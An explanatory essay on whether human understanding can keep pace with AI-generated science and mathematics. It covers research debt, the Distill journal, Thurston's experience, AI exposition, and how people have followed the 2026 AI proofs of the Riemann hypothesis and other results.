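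They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth. If AI makes some hypotheses much easier to test, scientists will test more of those and may think they are covering every possibility. Messeri and Crockett compare this to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves all of it vulnerable to the same disease. Better AI wouldn't necessarily help, because the problem comes from what scientists choose to study and whom they trust.

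Their paper argues its case without measuring the effect. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) later reported the pattern described in their title, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*. This supports the warning about narrowing, but it doesn't show that scientists understand less, since a field might study fewer topics and understand each one better.

### What a survey of scientists can't measure

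In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), most of whom are at Google or Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had changed their work. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a shift toward safer questions, the direction Messeri and Crockett feared.

About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent AI users.

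Saving seven hours on 40 hours' work would be substantial, making someone about 1.2 times as fast. But even if understanding sped up by the same factor, the lag formula would give a delay of only about five weeks when machine output doubles every 129 days.

The survey can't show whether understanding sped up. A scientist who saves seven hours by having AI write code and draft papers may understand their subject no better than before. A growing backlog could come from scientists who understand their subject better and so have more ideas, or from a chatbot that lists many hypotheses on request. Asking scientists whether they understand more wouldn't settle the question either, because people often overrate their understanding until they have to explain something.

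A better study would give scientists a yearly transfer test, asking them to predict the results of new experiments in their field and give their reasons. It would compare their performance with that of colleagues who have less access to AI.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest a simpler record that fields could start keeping now. Scientists would label some findings as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining them. People could still use these findings, as doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century before anyone fully understood how it worked. Counting the labeled findings would show whether the gap was growing, provided that scientists had to pass some test before removing a label.

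## Research debt and whether AI can do the work of explaining

A finding that scientists have verified but don't yet understand leaves work for everyone who wants to build on it. Research debt is the effort a field leaves to later readers when it publishes results without distilling them. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) takes the idea from technical debt, programmers' term for the trouble that hastily written software causes later.

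Olah and Carter list four kinds of research debt, which the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* reproduces. Poor exposition means that nobody has explained an important idea well, so each reader has to struggle with it. Undigested ideas are still in their original rough form, without the analogies and ways of thinking that would make them easy. Bad abstractions and notation often survive because they came first. Physicists, for instance, still call an electron's charge negative, so an object with extra electrons counts as having less charge. Noise is the mass of papers that researchers can't easily filter, because they can have to struggle through a paper just to get a one-sentence summary of it. Olah and Carter think experts experience research debt mainly as noise.

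### One explainer and a thousand readers

Olah and Carter write the total effort as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining an idea, b is the effort each reader needs to understand it, and N is the number of readers. Suppose an author spends 20 hours writing up a result and each reader then needs 10 hours. With a thousand readers, the total is

20 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,020 hours

If the author spends another 200 hours on a better explanation, and each reader then needs only four hours, the total is

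220 + 4 × 1,000 = 4,220 hours

The extra 200 hours save readers 6,000 hours. With a large enough audience, even tiny improvements matter. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so one second saved per reader would add up to about 28 hours.

The author spends the 200 hours and gets none of the 6,000 back. In Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers can't justify taking time away from getting new results. They doubted that the main problem was researchers deliberately making their work look difficult. People who want to specialize in distillation have no career path and few role models, because colleagues don't see it as a real research contribution.

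For a paper with few readers, the author may be right not to write the better explanation. It needs 34 readers to save as much time as it takes, and with only ten it takes 140 hours more than it saves.

The same arithmetic limits the size of a field. If people have 500 hours a year to follow their colleagues, and each colleague's work takes 10 hours, they can follow 50 colleagues. If each colleague's work takes four hours, they can follow 125. When a field outgrows that limit, Olah and Carter argue, people specialize and the field fragments.

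### What happened to Distill

Olah and others tried to fix the incentives by starting a journal, Distill, which operated from 2016 to 2021. It published explanations and interactive articles as scientific papers so authors could get academic credit for them. It also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating ideas.

The editors of Distill (2021) no longer believed in this plan when they suspended the journal. They had found that open-minded institutions took a good interactive article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones didn't, even if a journal published it. They had also decided that the main obstacles were the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it needed. Editors had spent more than 50 hours improving some early articles, about as much work as writing a short one themselves, and several burned out. In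 *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) recalls deleting a whole draft and starting again a couple of times, even with the editors' help.

Effort and incentives are hard to separate here. Fifty hours was too much partly because the editors were volunteers with regular jobs. Distill is good evidence that a new journal can't create credit that employers are unwilling to give, but it's weaker evidence about what would happen if employers hired people to distill.

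### Thurston's two fields

Long before Distill, the mathematician William Thurston blamed the credit system for similar problems in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He argued that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it, and that theorems matter as a means to that understanding. He compared bare answers to a printout of the first 10,000 prime numbers, which people new to computers sometimes make before realizing they didn't really want it.

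Thurston had seen what happened to two fields he had transformed. As a young researcher, he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the most important ones in a style that assumed background few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed many good questions remained, but newcomers found his proofs too hard to learn and wanted theorems of their own to prove.

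When Thurston later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he was slower to publish proofs and spent more time teaching the concepts. About 1,200 people received his course notes, and some seminars spent three weeks working through the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the topologists needed the lecture and the analysts didn't. This field thrived, partly, Thurston thought, because he had left room for other people to earn credit.

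One career is weak evidence, since the two subjects were different and Thurston was better known when he took up the second. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted his essay, warned in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to what others need. *As Thurston Says* criticizes writers on education for drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions differ and change.

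However, Thurston's view of the purpose of mathematics now has wide support. Goedecke (2026) reports in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that almost 5,000 mathematicians have signed a declaration calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The signatories include 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. AI systems that publish proofs faster than people can learn them could drive people away from many fields at once, as Thurston's work did with foliations.

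### What a cheap explainer changes

AI could also reduce research debt by making explanations faster to produce. Suppose an AI system drafts the better explanation in the earlier example, and an expert spends 12 hours correcting it instead of 200 hours writing it. The explanation then needs only two readers, instead of 34, to save as much time as the expert spent on it. Distill's editors thought that for every paper of strong public interest, thousands have an audience of only a handful of researchers. AI might help most with those thousands, because distilling them would rarely be worth a person's time.

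AI could also supply some of the design skills that Distill's authors lacked, as it did for Dunn's interactive figures on the Riemann hypothesis. It could write one version of a proof for topologists and another for analysts, and answer the same question as often as a reader asked it.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among other uses, and finds that they need considerable supervision. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct.

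Checking takes more time when every reader gets a different explanation. An expert who spends 12 hours correcting a shared explanation does it once for all 1,000 readers. If each reader gets a personal version and spends an hour checking it, the checking takes 1,000 hours. That is still much less than the 6,000 hours saved, so personal explanations could be worthwhile for readers who are able to check them, though many aren't.

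### Translating a proof and explaining it

Making writing easier helps with poor exposition, but Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often has to transform the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. In *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, Farmer (2026) similarly distinguishes between translating a formal proof into ordinary language and explaining it.

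Consider the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A formal proof might check this for n = 1, then show that if it holds for one number it holds for the next, because

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

Software could translate this into fluent English, and a reader would have good reason to believe the result. An explanation might instead start with a single dot. Three more dots around two of its sides make a 2-by-2 square, and five more make a 3-by-3 square. Each odd number is the number of dots it takes to extend one square to the next. A reader who sees this might guess that something similar works for cubes, with each new layer covering three faces of the last cube, and find that 1 + 7 + 19 = 27. Someone who had only followed the algebra could discover this too, but would have less reason to look for it.

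Farmer considers translation relatively easy, but says the result is still designed to certify the theorem. Automatic explanation, which he calls "autoexplanation", is harder because it requires a deep understanding of both the mathematical context and the audience. At Thurston's workshop, the same argument took two minutes for some people and an hour for others, which supports Farmer's point about the audience.

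Farmer also predicts that effective explanation will need human creativity for the foreseeable future. This is less convincing, because current models know a great deal of mathematical context and can ask readers about their background. But a model explaining the odd numbers can reuse a picture that people found long ago, while for a new proof it would have to find one itself.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He describes their proofs as often cryptic and ad hoc, with elaborate calculations and needless complications. He says that people's early drafts can be just as bad, but that people try not to leave them that way.

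Some evidence suggests that models can write better than this. Tao describes the First Proof project, in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The systems used models available in May 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, the referees judged the text, and nobody tested what readers learned from it.

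Cohn's other argument applies however good the models are. He says that people must question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves to understand them deeply, and that passively absorbing knowledge from a skilled teacher, a personal tutor or a book isn't enough. This fits the tutoring trial in Turkey, where students who practiced with plain GPT-4 later did worse without it. An AI that sets good exercises could still help, since Cohn accepts that instruction can guide people. But some of b will always be the reader's own work, which limits the speed-up, as in Amdahl's formula.

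### When polish hides the difficulty

Badly designed AI help could even increase b. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through or even obscure the most interesting and novel ones. He expects models to get better at exposition but warns that they could make a proof too smooth.

Polishing can remove what he calls natural friction, the traces of where an author struggled. A reader might then spend five minutes on a routine step and the same on the central difficulty, which deserves a week.

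Tao's example of useful friction is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes that Tao made when he was young and frustrated. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. But Thurston's papers on foliations, which were also hard to read, discouraged graduate students from entering the field. Friction seems to help readers who persist, and Tao is an unusually capable one.

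An author could tell readers where to slow down, so clumsy prose isn't needed for that. AI systems could also mark the difficult steps, but a step that took a machine many attempts may be easy for a person, and vice versa. Recording where human readers get stuck and marking those places would probably work better.

### From a proof to a textbook

Tao's essay describes what has to happen before a proof becomes part of a field's shared understanding. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without helping mathematics. Some solutions are wrong, so mathematicians have to verify them. A verified proof may still be unreadable, so someone has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept the result before the field can work it into its standard theory. The table lists these five stages, the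 backlogs he predicts, and an assessment of where AI could help.

| Stage | Backlog Tao expects before this stage | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | None | Nearly all of it |
| Verifying it | Unchecked AI proofs | Nearly all of it, except confirming what the formal statement means |
| Writing it up | Verified proofs with no readable account | Drafts and examples, and perhaps finding the main idea |
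| Acceptance by other mathematicians | Readable proofs waiting for volunteer referees | Screening papers and tutoring readers |
| Becoming standard theory | Published proofs not yet in definitive form | Comparing possible definitions and proofs |

The first backlog already existed when Tao wrote in August. A public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős contained dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. Proof assistants can clear much of this backlog, as they did for the unique games conjecture, but the certified proofs then add to the next backlog.

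Tao thinks that authors and their tools can encourage acceptance but can't bring it about alone. AI could help referees by rejecting papers with missing attributions or incoherent explanations, though he doesn't think it can replace them. Thurston observed that people who share a background can often pass on the idea of a proof in minutes, and read a 15- to 20-page paper in hours or days. Much of the delay for others comes from acquiring that background, so an AI tutor might also help by teaching it faster.

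The human time this stage needs depends on what counts as absorbing a result. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe OpenAI's October 6 release as industrial pollution that will overwhelm finite human attention. The release contained 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. If one expert spent ten hours on each manuscript, reading them all would take 7,220 hours, or about an hour and a half for each person who signed the mathematicians' declaration. Mathematicians clearly have enough time to read each manuscript once, at least if an expert can follow it in ten hours.

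In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) argues that understanding takes time at a pace people can sustain, so mathematics will need many more people even if AI makes each of them more effective. He imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year understanding a set of AI-generated ideas, with AI help. If a group of five spent six months on each of the 372 problems, the total would be 930 person-years. Sahai has only extraordinary ideas in mind, so the actual total could be much lower. Adding people helps, but a fixed increase in their number is a constant-factor gain. By Olah and Carter's reasoning, a larger field also gives each member more colleagues to follow.

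Making results part of standard theory involves more than rewriting them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. AI systems might speed up the search for definitions by rewriting a whole library with several rival ones and comparing how many proofs become shorter. This would give mathematicians evidence in days that they now collect over years of use, though shorter proofs aren't always easier to understand.

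Researchers would still have to agree on which definition to adopt. An AI system could rewrite every physics textbook so that electrons had positive charge, but students would have to learn both conventions until physicists agreed to switch.

### Credit for explaining

Few people will do the human part of this work unless it helps their careers. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) argues that solving problems was a fairly accurate proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but no longer is. His August essay recommends giving less weight to being first to solve a problem and more to exposition, refereeing and reworking results. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for original "motivated explanations", like the credit mathematicians have traditionally received for new proofs. Cohn expects the norms to change, perhaps quickly.

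This could give distillers the career that Distill couldn't. But if committees judge explanations by how clear they seem, people could use AI to produce impressive ones in bulk, and apparent clarity would fail as a proxy, as the old one did. Committees could instead give readers of an explanation a transfer test. That would take longer than counting publications, and it might be hard to find enough readers to test for specialized work.

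## The AI proofs of 2026 and how far people have followed them

Mathematicians usually check a long new proof and learn it at the same time, so when they are slow to accept one, it's hard to tell whether they doubt it or find it difficult. For some of the most famous theorems of 2026, software quickly confirmed that the proof was correct, and the only remaining task was to understand it. These cases are the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on whether people can follow reasoning that began in a machine.

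In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong contributor djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found that about three famous problems a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, compared with 13 in 2026, all with AI.

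A counterexample can settle a problem without teaching anyone much. But djbinder found that counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of these AI results therefore come with an argument that someone could learn.

### A proof its discoverer hadn't mastered

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on November 20. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). There was no paper, because Alpöge hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and didn't want to post an enormous document that nobody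 could read. Pagel gives an estimated length of more than 250,000 pages for such a document, which would take about seven years to read at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, every day.

Computers needed far less time to check the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks from the day of the release. The fastest independent checker accepted the whole proof in three minutes and 15 seconds.

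People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities could do this within a day because Alpöge had proved the version already in mathlib, which specialists had vetted. The vetting mattered because an early version, which Fukui describes, also covered the point s = 1, where the zeta function has no value and Lean fills in an arbitrary one. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and mathlib's statement now excludes s = 1.

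None of this explained the theorem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's remark in The Register: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between establishing that a theorem is true and explaining it. This differs from ordinary research debt because even the discoverer could not teach the whole argument, and Claude had proposed one of its decisive choices.

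Fukui thinks people must clear this debt because "methods only travel through minds". That seems too strong, since an AI system could apply the method to another problem without anyone understanding it. But people can't use the method themselves until someone explains it to them.

### The argument in outline

The online atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the best short account of how the proof fits together. It divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 places in the Lean code.

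The atlas starts from a sum over prime numbers and their powers, with the expected smooth growth taken away:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) · (y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ) · y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, G(y) differs from a small constant by at most about 0.046 times the square root of y. When y is a trillion, the sum is about 26 trillion and G(y) is within about 46,000 of zero.

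Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G. The wave's height grows like y^β, where β is the real part of the zero. The hypothesis says that β is ½ for every zero except some well-understood "trivial" ones, so the waves from the other zeros all grow like the square root of y. A zero with β = 0.6 would add a wave 100 times as tall as these at y = 10²⁰, apart from a constant factor.

The proof first sets a ceiling. It combines many sums like G with positive weights and shows that the total stays below

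x^(½ + 9ε)

where ε can be as small as one likes. The ceiling doesn't have to hold everywhere. It holds throughout certain windows, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows as far out as one cares to look.

The proof then shows that a stray zero would contradict the upper bound. Suppose there were one at β = 0.6. It would produce a wave that grows like x^0.6, but setting ε to 0.005 gives a bound of x^0.545, which the wave would eventually exceed. The positive weights guarantee that the wave doesn't cancel out in the total. The proof detects the wave with a Mellin transform, which works a little like picking out one note in a chord.

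This rules out zeros to the right of ½. Nontrivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs around ½, so there can't be any to the left either.

A reader who has followed this much can answer some new questions, which is a modest success on a transfer test. For example, if mathematicians had proved only a ceiling of about x^0.6, the same argument would rule out zeros to the right of 0.6 and leave the rest undecided.

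But the reader can't say why the ceiling holds, which is the part the atlas identifies as difficult. The ceiling comes from chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A chain has about √x links, or about a million when x is a trillion, and the proof also needs deep results from other parts of number theory. The atlas includes a separate Lean check of the later steps, which show that the ceiling implies the hypothesis. Its account of the ceiling itself rests mostly on reading the code, which is part of the complete proof that Lean accepted.

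### Maps, guides and a shorter proof

Other aids appeared within days. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a map that draws each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle. Visitors can search for a term such as "theta lifts", see which files depend on which, and open the code. However, software guessed which field of mathematics each file belongs to, and its guesses match a language model's reading only about half the time. The map's links to the steps of Alpöge's argument follow one reader's interpretation, based on searches and partial reading. The map helps readers find material in the proof quickly, but they learn little from it about why the theorem holds.

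The mathematician Michael Rubinstein went further with a 265-page guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini for readers who know classical number theory. The guide derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from a central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Readers can work through the simplest case in full and see which claims they are taking on trust. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but it too leaves something unproved, in this case an arithmetic bound.

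The atlas, the guide and Holtz's derivation all explain the analysis, which the atlas describes as well understood, but leave the hardest arithmetic to the machine. How quickly they were produced is therefore weak evidence about how long people will take to follow the arithmetic.

The Lean code has also shrunk. Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote it in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. By Fukui's count, which includes lines that aren't code, the compact edition is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. If rewriting cut people's reading time by that factor for every machine proof, the lag formula would give a delay of about two and a half years when output doubles every 129 days. But much of what Sernau's team removed was probably clutter from a hurried first version, which can be removed only once.

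Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a baffling AI proof may have an equivalent but clearer version, and that the obvious first measure of clarity is how short the proof is, given a shared library of known ideas. In the 1980s he worked on a system that took a similar approach to programs. It searched them for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine, in the hope that people would find the result easier to understand.

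The rewrite is evidence that better versions exist and that AI can help find them quickly. It doesn't support judging them by length alone, since the edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Letovsky allows that other criteria may matter.

An open online collaboration may take on some of the remaining work. Fukui reports that the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed one, a Polymath project, with a human-readable proof among its goals. Lean makes the work easier to divide, because someone trying to explain one of Rubinstein's thirteen claims has good reason to think the other twelve are true, provided the guide has translated them correctly from the code. If the project succeeds, its readers should be able to say why the chains of theta lifts work and whether the trick might help elsewhere.

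### The unique games proof

OpenAI's October 6 release gave people hundreds of results to understand at once. According to Pagel, just under half came with Lean proofs. For the rest, readers have to check the results while learning them, as they traditionally have.

Texts that Aaronson published show how much of the unique games proof Dana Moshkovitz, an expert, understood after one evening with AI help. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a test catch errors by looking at only a few places. She saw that this proof uses a completely new code, with a strange recursive construction, instead of either of two familiar ones. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using yet another code.

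The guarantees she got from Astra were that one component is complete and sound, which roughly means that it accepts what it should and rejects what it should. With these guarantees, she could follow what the component does for the rest of the proof, just as Simon's observer can follow the heat in a building with one thermometer per room. But they don't explain why the component works.

Moshkovitz also noticed that the paper uses earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results don't prevent this. A newcomer probably wouldn't have known to worry about them.

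Better writing could fix part of the problem. A commenter quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon says that even experts found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read. According to the commenter, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the unique games proof and got one. The commenter wonders why OpenAI hadn't done that itself.

The question is fair, because a model can easily gather scattered claims and tidy up irrelevant citations. Explaining how the new code gets around the impossibility results is harder. Specialists could judge Fortnow's version by asking someone who has read it which assumption of those results the new code avoids.

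People are also revising the papers together. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's write-ups and asked for volunteers to review them by subject.

There are early signs of deeper understanding elsewhere. On October 19, Terence Tao posted a sketch of a recent proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. These zeros would be exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis for relatives of the zeta function. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed exploring such arguments through an older, solved problem, which asked whether a famous list of nine numbers has a tenth member. Trying an argument on a related problem is close to a transfer test. Tao is an exceptional reader, though, so his speed shows what is possible more than what is typical.

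### How AI proofs of Euclid differ

AI proofs might be hard to follow because AI systems build arguments differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with much easier mathematics. Three models proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek geometry textbook, without seeing Euclid's proofs. For each proposition, they could cite only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The researchers compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

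Li, Zhou and colleagues scored similarity as the number of citations two proofs share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Proofs from repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.68 against each other but only about 0.37 against Heath's. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's, a pattern the researchers call "building from the ground up".

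A low score doesn't necessarily mean a different argument. Suppose Heath cites three earlier propositions, and a model cites the same three plus five basic assumptions that Euclid used without comment. The score is 3/8, or about 0.38, even though the reasoning is the same. The instructions also required the models to list every citation they used, which probably made their lists longer.

The researchers' sorting of the proofs is more informative. An AI judge did most of the sorting, and human experts checked all the proofs it marked as errors and a sample of those it marked as taking a different route.

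| Model | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different level of detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 63% | 35% |

Most of the AI proofs therefore follow Euclid's reasoning, with varying amounts of detail. The two newer models differ from Opus in opposite directions, so there is no sign that AI proofs in general are moving toward or away from human ones.

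Opus took a different route from Euclid more often on harder propositions, in 10% of its proofs where the human proof was short and 69% where it was long. If this pattern holds beyond Euclid, unfamiliar routes will be most common in the proofs that people already find hardest.

The study doesn't show whether readers find the AI style harder. It could be harder for an expert, who knows the Pythagorean theorem as a single chunk and gains nothing from seeing part of it derived again. A beginner who hasn't learned the later theorems might prefer a proof that doesn't need them. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words compared with 314 for Heath's. Li, Zhou and colleagues could give both versions to readers and then test the readers on a related proposition.

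### Whether people need to understand the proofs

De Toffoli and Duede would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people insight. They also value the independence such arguments allow, since a reader of an ordinary proof can in principle check everything without taking anyone's word for it. The Riemann proof offers an unusual form of this independence. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the checks without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, but they do have to trust the software.

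The contrast with older mathematics is less sharp than De Toffoli and Duede suggest. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. De Toffoli and Duede's definition also oddly implies that Alpöge's argument will become a proof if someone explains it, even though the files Lean accepts will be the same.

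Others expect people to understand the proofs in time. The commenter quoted by theHigherGeometer predicts that people will read the proofs, fix them if necessary and produce enlightening accounts, but warns that each of these "will take time". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage looks forward to learning the proof as mathematicians collectively come to understand it. But Persiflage also points out that another year of progress like the last would bring many more results of similar importance. People might eventually understand every one of these proofs even as the number of unexplained proofs grows each year.

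In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) is concerned more with whether people keep control of mathematics than with whether they keep up with it. He argues that people have to decide which mathematics matters, and that no machine can decide what matters to them. He thinks that even if AI does most of the technical work, society needs many mathematically trained people to avoid deferring blindly to its output.

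People can set some goals without following the proofs. They wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone could. Choosing what to do next is harder. Pagel thinks the 17 million lines almost certainly contain a new technique or a new connection between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows what or where it is. Braverman is happy for AI to help people explore and evaluate such techniques and connections. But mathematicians who don't understand a technique at all can't judge whether it deserves years of their attention, so in practice they would be accepting the AI's recommendation.

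### What a few months can show

The Riemann proof offers the most detailed record so far of how quickly people and AI systems can start explaining a machine's argument. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

| Step | Days after release |
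|---|---|
| Independent software accepts the proof | 0 |
| Rubinstein's 265-page guide, with thirteen claims unproved | 2 |
| Sernau's shorter Lean proof | 5 |
| Thorne's talk | 11 |
| Holtz's short derivation, with an arithmetic bound unproved | 12 |

This is very fast by historical standards. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but a gap remained until 2004. Much of that delay went into finding and filling gaps, which Lean can now prevent or expose, so the old cases are a poor guide to how long understanding alone takes. The Riemann hypothesis is also unusually famous, and few of OpenAI's 372 results will draw a large audience.

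Early data will also make understanding look quicker than it is. By December 5, only 60 days had passed since OpenAI's release, so nobody could have seen a proof take longer than that to understand. An average over the proofs that people had already understood would leave out all the slow ones. If half the proofs take a month to understand and half take five years, the average on that date would be one month.

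To tell whether the next proof takes people more or less time to follow, researchers need comparable cases from several years. They could start with a random sample from the October release and check every few months whether any person can explain each result and apply its main idea to a new problem. They would have to choose the sample now, before they know which proofs people find easy.
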